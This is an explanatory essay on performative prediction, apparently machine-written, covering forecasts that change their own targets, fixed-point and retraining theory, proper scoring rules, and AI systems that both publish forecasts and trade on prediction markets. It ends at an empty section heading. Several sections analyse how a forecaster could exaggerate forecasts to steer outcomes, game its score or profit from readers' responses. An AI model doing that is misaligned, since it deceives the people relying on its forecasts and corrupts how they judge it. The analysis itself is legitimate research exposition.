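# AI forecasters that influence what they predict and trade on it

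## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

A forecast can change the event it describes because people read it and act on it. Suppose a property website estimates that a house is worth $400,000. The owner has no better figure and asks for that much. The buyer has seen the same estimate and does not haggle much, so the house sells for $398,000. The estimate now looks almost exactly right, and perhaps it was. But the owner might have asked for $380,000 without the website, and nobody can tell from the sale price alone how much the estimate affected it.

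A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the probability or size of what it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something instead of describing something. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word's use in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which started a research field.

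The problem becomes more serious when the forecaster also trades on the events it forecasts, as some AI systems now do. Such a system can profit from how people respond to its published forecasts, and its own orders can also move prices.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A bank run is the standard example of a forecast that makes itself true. A bank lets its customers withdraw their deposits on any day, but it has lent most of the money out in long-term loans. If a respected analyst predicts that the bank will fail, depositors who believe the analyst withdraw their money. Depositors who think the bank is sound have a reason to do the same, because they expect the others to withdraw and the last people in the queue may get nothing. The bank then sells its loans at a loss to pay them all, and it can fail even if everyone correctly believed it was sound before the prediction.

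An epidemic forecast can make itself inaccurate by changing what people do. If health officials predict 100,000 cases by the end of winter, and people respond by staying at home and getting vaccinated, only 40,000 might fall ill. The forecast would be off by 60,000 because the warning worked, so grading the officials on their error alone would penalize them for helping to prevent cases.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) explains how statistical models in hospitals can lead to actions that make their predictions come true or prevent them from coming true. Some models estimate how likely a patient is to die. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient then dies. Other models estimate how likely a discharged patient is to return within a short period. If that estimate is high, the hospital may arrange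 follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The direction of the effect depends on how staff respond to a high score, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the model. Similarly, a bank that predicts default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A forecast's accuracy can also depend on how many people act on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to drivers leaving a concert. A small cross-country road remains the fastest if a handful of drivers take it, but if most of the crowd does, the road jams and the prediction fails.

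### A linear example

A short equation captures these cases in a simplified form:

y = v + a(p − v)

Here p is the published forecast and y is the outcome. An honest forecaster publishes v, the outcome that occurs when v itself is published. The influence, a, is how far y moves when p moves by one unit.

Suppose a share would end the month at $100 after an honest forecast (v = 100), but the forecaster publishes $120. Some investors believe the forecast and buy. If the influence is 0.5, the share ends the month at $100 + 0.5 × ($120 − $100) = $110. Half of the $20 exaggeration came true, so the forecast misses by only $10.

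To grade forecasts, researchers use a loss, a number that grows as a forecast gets worse. A common choice is the squared error, (p − y)². With v = 100 and p = 120 throughout, the influence alone decides how bad the forecast looks:

| Influence a | Outcome y | Error p − y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 90 | 30 | 900 |

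When a = 0, the forecast has no effect on the outcome, and ordinary ideas about accuracy apply. When a = 1, the outcome matches whatever number the forecaster publishes. The forecaster could publish 80 or 300 and be exactly right either way, so nobody could learn anything about v from the error. When a is negative, people's response pushes the outcome away from the published number, as when the public heeds an epidemic warning. The forecaster exaggerated by 20 in every row of the table, so a small loss is poor evidence of honesty unless one knows how much the forecast influenced the outcome.

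The outcome after an honest forecast, v, can differ from the outcome with no forecast. To forecast winter cases honestly, officials have to allow for the precautions their announcement will prompt. If they get this right, p equals v, the second term disappears, and the forecast comes true whatever the value of a. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point.

Real responses, including the concert traffic, seldom follow a straight line. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, states the same idea more generally for prediction markets, exchanges where people bet on events. The outcome depends on underlying causes, chance and the public probability. If the derivative of the outcome with respect to that probability is zero, the market only reflects events. If it is not zero, the market also affects them. In the linear example, this derivative equals *a*. Nechepurenko adds that a large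 price move does not establish that the market affects the outcome. That requires estimating the derivative, which is much harder than observing a price.

### The publication channel and the trading channel

In all the cases so far, the forecaster has influence because other people or systems read the forecast and respond, which can be called the publication channel. A forecaster that trades also has influence through the trading channel, because its own orders move the price.

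The trading channel works through price impact, which is how far a given volume of orders moves the price. A trader who wants to buy a large number of shares takes the cheapest offers first and then has to accept more expensive ones, which raises the price. Price impact is large in a thin market, where few people are offering to trade. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, price impact in the 2024 presidential election contract fell by more than a factor of ten over the ten months of trading, according to data that Nechepurenko cites, so the same order could move the price far more at the start of the campaign than near its end.

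A trader's gain depends on their position, the amount of an asset or contract they hold. The position is positive if the trader gains when the price rises. Someone who holds 1,000 shares bought at $100 makes $10,000 if the price goes to $110. On prediction markets, the usual asset is an event contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents therefore works as a probability forecast of 0.4, meaning a 40% chance that the event happens. A trader who thinks the event is less likely can take a negative position by buying the opposite side, a NO contract.

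A forecaster can bet against the outcome it considers likely. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, lists its system's probabilities next to its bets. The system gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning the 2026 Seoul mayoral election, while the market price implied 90%. Because its estimate was lower, the system bought 29,566 NO contracts at 10 cents each in a simulated portfolio, which gained $26,609 when Chong lost. A reader who saw only the 87% would have guessed that the system stood to gain from a Chong victory.

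Fybish and Susnjak count weather prediction among the fields where feedback is less common. A storm warning may reduce the number of people the storm kills, but it doesn't change the storm, and the forecaster has no financial position in it. An ordinary trader has a position and some price impact, but usually keeps the forecast private. The trader profits if events favor the position. For a trader with a large order, price impact is mostly a nuisance, because each purchase makes the next one more expensive.

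A system that both publishes forecasts and trades can profit from readers' response to its forecast, which neither channel allows alone. In the linear example, suppose the share trades at 100 before the forecast comes out. The system buys at that price and publishes a forecast of 120, and the price rises to 110. It gains $10 per share, less any increase in the purchase price caused by its own buying. An honest forecast of 100 would earn nothing. The system needs no knowledge that other traders lack, except perhaps a good estimate of *a*. Zillow, an American property website, combined publishing and buying in a milder form when it bought homes at its own published estimates.

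Trading affects the outcome less directly for event contracts than for shares. A share forecaster predicts the share's price, so an order moves the outcome directly. An election contract pays according to the votes, which buying the contract doesn't directly change. The trader can still profit by selling at a higher price before election day. The order may also affect the election indirectly, because a prediction market's price is a public forecast. A large order changes the price that journalists quote, so trading can influence the event through the published forecast.

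Nechepurenko argues that market odds affect politics mainly through donors, party officials and the media, since ordinary voters respond much less to them. After the presidential debate of June 2024, the Polymarket odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day, and people in politics began to treat the odds themselves as news. But some price jumps fade quickly. The contract on a Trump victory rose by 11 cents after the same debate and was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later. It rose by nearly as much after the assassination attempt in July, and stayed up. Nechepurenko expects lasting moves to influence people more than brief ones. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of price records from three events and some of Nechepurenko's own judgements about the trading. It does not include measurements of what donors or officials did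 because of the price.

### AI systems that forecast and trade

The parts of such a system are now consumer products. On September 23, 2026, the investing app Public launched AI agents that trade event contracts through Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, a customer explains a strategy in ordinary language, and the AI turns it into a plan with fixed rules. Once the customer approves the plan, it runs as fixed code, and the agent cannot trade outside the plan's conditions. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades.

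These agents trade but do not publish forecasts. They still matter to the publication channel because a customer can use the odds on Kalshi as a signal for the rest of a portfolio, for example with a rule that sells certain shares when the odds of an interest-rate cut fall. A public probability can then move money in the stock market without anyone reading it at the time.

Robinhood followed within a week on a larger scale. Its trading agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, are available to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The agents do research as well as trade, and customers can set them to look for opportunities overnight. Customers can also cap how much an agent trades and choose whether it needs their approval for each transaction. More than 150,000 customers had already opened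 accounts for agents through a more technical version that Robinhood released in May. Robinhood compares the agents' suggestions to those of a friend or the internet, and does not regard them as financial advice. But if thousands of customers ask the same model the same question and act on similar answers, the effect may be close to that of a published forecast.

AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, as Alexander (2026) reported in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Trading results have been more mixed. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real Kalshi accounts and let them trade on their own from January to March. GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% of its money, a version of Grok 4.20 lost 20% and GLM-4.7 lost 16%. Those were general-purpose models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Companies that specialise in forecasting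 report better results. One startup founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him but gives no evidence beyond the founder's word.

FutureSearch is the clearest public case of one system that both supplies forecasts to others and trades. It answers outsiders' questions for a fee, publishes its probabilities online and has traded with real money on Kalshi since June 9, 2026. The real account started with $100,000 and had a reported gain of 5.9% by August 11. It then held 70 open bets and showed none as settled, so the gain depends largely on market prices that could still reverse. The company's simulated Kalshi portfolio was up 49.8%, and its simulated Polymarket portfolio was down 19.6%.

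FutureSearch's published method for finding trades on Kalshi uses an AI filter to reject any market where a bettor could influence the outcome, such as a bet on a stunt. Questions about elections or inflation figures pass the filter because no single bettor can decide the outcome, but a widely read forecast could still move the contract's price. Nothing suggests that FutureSearch's forecasts have done so, and its trading account is too small to give it much reason to try.

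Bridgewater, a large investment firm, has far more money at stake. It states in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems "now manage billions of dollars" and that its AI forecaster matches expert human forecasters. AI tools also generate the investment logic for one of its strategies, according to its notice *Risks associated with use of AI tools*. Bridgewater has published research on the forecaster but does not describe any public feed of live forecasts. Its systems could therefore have a strong influence on what they forecast through trading but, as far as the firm has disclosed, hardly any through publication. FutureSearch, by contrast, shows its forecasts to anyone and trades with about $100,000.

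## Can a forecast that changes its target still come true?

An honest forecaster has to publish a number that will still be right after people have responded to it, and it is not obvious that such a number always exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can prove them wrong. A forecaster can try to adjust for the reaction in advance, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, which needs another adjustment, and so on. Two papers from 1954 showed that a correct forecast can still exist.

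### The 1954 proofs

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for an ordinary commodity, where a price forecast affects how much suppliers produce. Herbert Simon studied voters who hear an election forecast. All three concluded that if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast can be made public and still come true.

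Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. The actual share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So as the published number rises from 0% to 100%, the actual share starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the actual share never jumps as the forecast changes, it must equal the forecast at some point.

For example, if some voters support whoever seems to be losing, the candidate might get 60 − 0.2p percent of the vote when the pollster publishes p. A forecast of 60 then leads to 48, and a forecast of 48 leads to 50.4, but a forecast of 50 comes true. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to many quantities at once, such as the prices of a hundred goods.

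The argument fails without limits on the outcome. If a share always ended the month $1 above the forecast, however high the forecast was, no forecast would be right.

There may also be no correct forecast if the response to it changes abruptly at a cutoff. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose published chance of graduating is below 50%, and one pupil has a 70% chance with tutoring and a 40% chance without it. If the school publishes any number below 50%, the pupil gets tutoring and the chance becomes 70%. If it publishes 50% or more, the pupil gets no tutoring and the chance is 40%, so no published number is correct. Perdomo notes that school counselors often use a fixed cutoff on predicted probabilities to decide who gets extra attention.

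In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. Strictly speaking, he was right, because vote totals change by whole votes. This matters little in a large electorate, because if each extra vote in the forecast changes only a few voters' minds, at least one possible forecast will be wrong by only a few votes. Discreteness matters much more when one decision-maker applies a cutoff, as the school does.

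Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know exactly how suppliers will respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it. If half of them ignore it, a different number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

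Palacio-Vera's model contains two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If a group includes enough hermits, a forecaster who could predict its behavior correctly in private can also do so in public. In a group of trackers, the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. If the trackers fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if no private one could be, because the announcement gives everyone the same expectation.

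### Models that change their own data

A modern forecaster usually publishes the output of a statistical model and updates the model as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) extended the theory to this case.

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts, and z stands for one observed case, such as a loan applicant's income and whether the applicant repaid. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appear once the model with parameters θ is in use. The distribution map is the rule that assigns a distribution to each model. If forecasts had no effect, D(θ) would be the same for every θ.

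The model's loss on one case is ℓ(z; θ). Its average over the cases that the model itself brings about is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The symbol E stands for the average. Since θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes the forecasts and also the cases used to grade them. This leads to two definitions of a good model:

- A model θ is **performatively optimal** if PR(θ) ≤ PR(θ′) for every other model θ′.
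- A model θ is **performatively stable** if E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] for every other model θ′, with z drawn from D(θ) on both sides.

An analyst tests for stability by checking whether any other model would have better fitted the data that the model in use produced. Testing for optimality requires knowing what data every rival model would have produced in its place, so Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stability as much easier to certify.

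The theory also needs a measure of how strongly the data respond to the model. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance: if each distribution were a heap of soil, it would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. In the linear example, y = v + a(p − v), the only parameter is the forecast p, so ε is the size of the influence *a* without its sign.

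In the linear example, only p = v is stable unless *a* is 1, and it is also optimal because its error is zero. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. In a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, an event has probability 0.75 + 0.2(p − 0.75) after the forecaster publishes p. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the resulting probability exactly and has an average squared error of 0.1875. If the forecaster publishes 0.833 instead, the probability rises to only 0.767, so the forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183. The higher probability makes the outcome easier to forecast, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The performatively optimal forecast is therefore not the honest one, which matters for the choice of scoring rule.

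### What happens when the forecaster keeps retraining

Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining. They collect recent cases, fit a new model, put it to use and start again. The next model θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimizes the expected loss E[ℓ(z; θ)] on cases z drawn from D(θₜ), the distribution that the current model θₜ produced. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

In the linear example with squared error, the number that best fits last month's data is last month's outcome. The retrained forecaster therefore publishes the previous outcome as the new forecast. With v = 100 every month and a first forecast of 120, the published forecasts are:

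| Round | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 | a = 1 | a = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 120 | 70 |
| 3 | 105 | 105 | 120 | 145 |
| 4 | 102.5 | 97.5 | 120 | 32.5 |

Each round multiplies the distance from v by *a*. When *a* is 0.5, the distance halves every month and the forecasts approach 100. When *a* is −0.5, they approach 100 from alternating sides.

When *a* is −1.5, the errors relative to v are 20, −30, 45 and −67.5, and they keep growing. A farm market could behave like this. A high price forecast leads farmers to plant too much, so the price collapses. The next forecast is then low, so farmers plant too little and the price rises sharply. A forecast of 100 would still come true, as the 1954 proofs imply, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

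A more cautious forecaster could reach 100 by moving only halfway from the last forecast to the last outcome. The forecasts would then be 120, 95, 101.25 and 99.7. This works because the outcome overshoots 100, landing on the opposite side from the forecast. If *a* were 1.5, the outcome would land on the same side as the forecast but further from 100, so even a half step toward it would move the next forecast away from 100.

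When *a* is 1, every forecast is a fixed point, so retraining leaves the forecaster's first published number unchanged and provides no information about v.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general under three conditions:

- **The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ.** Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss is a bowl that curves upward by at least γ everywhere. The bowl has a single lowest point, and a slight tilt cannot move that point far.
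- **The loss is jointly smooth, with constant β.** The slope of the bowl changes by at most β when the parameters, or the data, move by one unit.
- **The sensitivity is small enough: ε < γ/β.**

If all three conditions hold, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance.

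The proof follows a change in the model around the loop. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, two different starting models get closer together with every round. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that *a* lies between −1 and 1, as in the table.

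Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold, even when the feedback is very weak. Their counterexample without strong convexity uses the loss yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y = εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ instead of a bowl. If y is even slightly positive, the best-fitting θ is −1. That choice makes y negative, so the best fit becomes +1, and the model alternates between −1 and +1 forever, however small ε is. The school with the tutoring cutoff has a similar problem. Its response jumps at the cutoff, so no finite ε describes it, and a school that kept retraining would alternate between publishing 40 and 70 forever.

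These results assume that the forecaster observes the whole distribution after each round. With a limited sample, the paper proves only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if ε is below half the previous limit. The proof also requires a number of cases in each round that grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded for each case.

The stable model is not generally the one with the lowest loss. But if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L when the data move by one unit, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal model. For the event with a 75% chance, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.2. The actual distance, between 0.75 and 0.833, is less than half of that.

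### When retraining finds the worst model

A stable model can be much worse than an optimal one, despite the distance limit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every condition for convergence holds and retraining still leads to the worst model available.

The example is an abstract formula, but it could describe a shop deciding how much to stock. The shop can stock any amount θ from 0 to 10. Customers prefer full shelves, so their interest is z = 0.8θ. The shop's profit is θz − θ²/2, and its loss is the negative of its profit.

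If the shop stocks 10, interest is 8 and the profit is 30. The owner calculates that, with interest at 8, a stock of 8 would have earned 32. But when the owner cuts the stock to 8, interest falls to 6.4 and the profit is only 19.2. With interest at 6.4, the best stock appears to be 6.4, which earns 12.3 once customers have responded. The stock falls by a fifth each round, shrinking toward zero, where the shop earns nothing.

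Zero is the only stable choice, because an owner who sees no interest has no reason to stock anything. It is also the worst choice in the range, and the best is 10, where the owner started. The owner calculated correctly each time but treated customers' interest as fixed, when it depended partly on the stock. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and so cannot tell whether their ideas would hold up elsewhere.

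In their formula, this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which is 0.5 to 1 for the shop. The distance limit for the shop is 16, which gives no protection because no two choices are more than 10 apart.

Miller and colleagues also found when it is safe to search for the optimal model directly. The performative risk is itself bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β) and data from a blend of two models is no harder to fit than a mixture of the data from each. A forecaster who makes small changes and keeps the ones that work better in use will then reach the optimum.

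### Forecasts that pass every test

The loss in the shop example measures profit. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that stable models can also fail when the loss measures forecast error.

Forecasters often judge themselves by calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 70% of the cases given a 70% forecast. A stricter standard also requires this within many subgroups, such as older patients or pupils from one district. Perdomo uses an equivalent standard called outcome indistinguishability. Forecasts meet it if no statistical test in a chosen collection can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecaster's own probabilities.

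Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find forecasts of this kind efficiently, even if the response jumps, as long as it may choose partly at random. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had proved only that a correct forecast exists, and only for continuous responses. Perdomo's method starts from algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated over many rounds, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms on real cases for n rounds and saves the forecasting rule from each round. For each new case, it then picks one of the saved rules at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

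The school could use randomness in the same way. It could publish a number just under 50% for a randomly chosen third of the pupils in the example and exactly 50% for the rest. The first group would get tutoring and graduate 70% of the time, and the others would graduate 40% of the time. Overall, half would graduate, so the forecasts would be calibrated on average, but chance would decide which pupils got a tutor.

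The same property can hide a very poor forecast. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average, and passes any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. But the average squared error is about 0.25, which is as bad as the worst fixed forecast. Always publishing 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01.

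A suspicious reader could compare how often the event happened after each of the two forecasts. It would happen 51% of the time after the lower one and 49% of the time after the higher one. The reader would need roughly 5,000 forecasts of each kind to distinguish that gap from chance. Even then, the reader would learn only of the small miscalibration, not that a different forecast could have made the event almost perfectly predictable.

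Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no events and squared error, forecasts that meet this standard for a suitable set of tests are performatively stable. We therefore cannot tell from calibration whether a forecaster has steered events toward a good or bad outcome. Low error is not a reliable guide either, because in the last example always forecasting 0 and always forecasting 1 are equally accurate, although the event almost never happens in the first case and almost always does in the second.

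### What the theory leaves open

Perdomo's result applies when forecasts affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, and when people respond to the same forecast in the same way each time. The basic framework similarly assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. Other researchers have since developed versions with memory, in which the population adapts step by step.

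The speed of the response also matters. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's new model treats them. A bank that must wait years for each round cannot keep retraining until the process converges. The researchers know of no solution when the data must come from real use. If the bank has a good simulation of its customers, it can run the rounds on a computer, but building the simulation requires much of the knowledge that retraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

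In the basic theory, people respond to the model's exact parameters, but most people see only the forecasts, and perhaps only a few of them. Some researchers have studied this kind of partial knowledge, though Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

They also know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a range of different models. Most experiments add an invented response to real data. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, took real credit records and simulated applicants who changed their details to get a better score. Such experiments can illustrate the theorems, but the researcher chooses the strength of the feedback, so only studies of real users can show how large *a* is in practice.

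Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against building voters' reactions into an election forecast, even if it would make the forecast more accurate. They would rather keep the forecast simple enough for outsiders to audit, and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. But Simon's pollster needs to know how voters react to find the number that will come true, so a pollster who follows this advice has to accept some error in exchange for a forecast that others can check.

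## Does rewarding accuracy make the forecaster honest?

A forecaster that has found a forecast that will come true won't necessarily publish it. Suppose the forecaster knows how people will respond to any number it publishes, holds no position in the outcome, and is rewarded only for accuracy. It has no reason to lie if its forecast doesn't influence the outcome, but it usually has one if the forecast has some influence.

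### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's reward based on the probability it published and the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the forecaster loses the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the published probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who publishes 70% loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

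If the event's true probability is q, the average loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the loss from misreporting. The second is the loss from uncertainty, which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast has no influence, q is fixed and the forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For an event with a 60% chance, the average loss is 0.24 if the forecaster publishes 60% and 0.28 if it publishes 80%.

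A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, whatever the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers train language models with an equivalent of this rule.

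These definitions hold q fixed while comparing different values of p. John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper on scoring, where he supposed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Forecasters can also have other reasons to be dishonest. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes a volcano forecaster who overstates the chance of an early eruption because only an eruption would bring a reward soon.

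### Why exaggeration pays

Now suppose that publishing p changes the event's probability to 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). The influence is 0.4, and the honest report is the fixed point, 60%. The quadratic rule gives these average losses:

| Published forecast | True probability | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.004 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
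| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 80%, although the event then has only a 68% chance. As in the earlier example of an event with a 75% chance, exaggerating makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score more than the 12-point error worsens it. Even a false claim of certainty scores as well as the honest report.

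A slight exaggeration carries an especially small penalty. If the forecaster publishes 61% instead of 60%, the true probability rises to 60.4%. The 0.6-point misreport adds 0.000036 to the expected loss, while the loss from uncertainty falls by about 0.0008, more than 20 times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, but the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so some exaggeration is always worthwhile here.

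The incentive arises because the scoring rule itself gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. A forecaster that has published 60% will lose 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it is better off if the event happens. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), an informal essay later developed into a paper, compares this forecaster to a trader who has bought contracts on an event at every price up to the one they think is fair. The trader may then buy a few more at a slight loss if that makes the event more likely and the earlier contracts more valuable. A forecaster with a real position has such a stake before it publishes anything.

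Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a formula for the best report under the quadratic rule. In the notation of the linear example, with *a* below 0.5, it is

p = v + a(2v − 1)/(2 − 4a)

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. When the honest report v is 60%, an influence of 0.1 raises the best report only to about 61%, and an influence of 0.3 raises it to 67.5%. At 0.45 the best report is already 100%. If v is exactly 50%, the forecaster has no stake in either outcome and reports honestly. If v is below 50%, it exaggerates downward.

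If events happened 68% of the time after forecasts of 80%, a reader could usually detect the exaggeration from around a hundred such forecasts. But a reader who saw only the average score would conclude that the exaggerating forecaster was the better one.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that none of them rewards honesty in every case when forecasts have influence. For any strictly proper rule, and any honest report that gives every outcome some chance, they could construct a response to forecasts under which that report is the only fixed point but a false report scores higher. They also found that when a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that the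 best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome entirely.

They also proved a limit on how inaccurate the best-scoring report can be. It depends on three quantities: the influence, the forecaster's stake in the outcome, and how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the limit is

|p − q| ≤ a|p − 0.5|

where *a* is the greatest influence, ignoring its sign, that the forecast has anywhere in its range. In the worked case this gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, exactly the 12-point gap in the table. The distance between the best-scoring report and the honest one is at most this limit divided by 1 − a, provided *a* is below 1. That gives 20 points, again the exact figure.

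The size of the problem depends on the scoring rule. With an influence of 0.25, the gap between the published and true probabilities can reach 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic rule but only about 5 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule also discourages false certainty, because it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster if an event it declared impossible happens.

A client can do much better when the event has only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed how a client who knows an upper limit on the influence can construct a rule that keeps the gap as small as the client likes. Under their rule, the penalty for misreporting grows exponentially as the published probability rises, so a small exaggeration loses the forecaster more than it gains.

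The problem with rules of this type is how much their penalties vary. Keeping the gap within one percentage point when the influence is 0.4 requires penalizing a small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Reducing the permitted gap to half a point raises that ratio to more than 600,000. A client would have to pay a human expert cents for accuracy on some questions and thousands of dollars on others. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

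Even this solution fails with three or more outcomes. For any given influence, some amount of inaccuracy remains possible under every proper scoring rule. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only move its report up or down, and a rule can penalize both directions. With three, it can also move between reports that would earn equal scores if they were true. A pollster might overstate candidate B's chances and understate C's because this makes A's victory more certain. The proof guarantees only a small inaccuracy, roughly 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak. The proof therefore rules out near-perfect honesty, but a rule could still keep forecasts accurate enough for many purposes.

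To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for a forecast with five outcomes and looked for the best report under the quadratic rule. The computer didn't finish 52 cases in time. In the other 948, the inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the published and true probabilities, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome, 7 too low on another and correct on the rest has an inaccuracy of about 0.100.

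These figures come from randomly generated worlds in which forecasts have a lot of influence. The published results imply an average influence of about 0.56, measured in the direction where the response was strongest. Most real forecasts probably have less influence, so their errors would tend to be smaller. The location of the fixed point mattered slightly more than the strength of the influence, since the forecaster has a larger stake when some outcomes are already much more likely than others.

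Asking what would happen under each possible decision does not remove the incentive to misreport either. Suppose an investor asks for the chance that each of two projects would succeed if funded, and will fund the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster gets the first project funded, and its average squared error is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the investor funds the second, and the average squared error falls to 0.19 because a project that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with even odds.

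The forecast for the funded project is then exactly right, and nobody tests the false forecast for the other project. Yet the investor has half the chance of success that an honest report would have given. Boeken and colleagues adapted this case from earlier work and proved more generally that if forecasts can affect the choice of action at all, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees a correct forecast even for the action the client takes.

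### When several forecasts would come true

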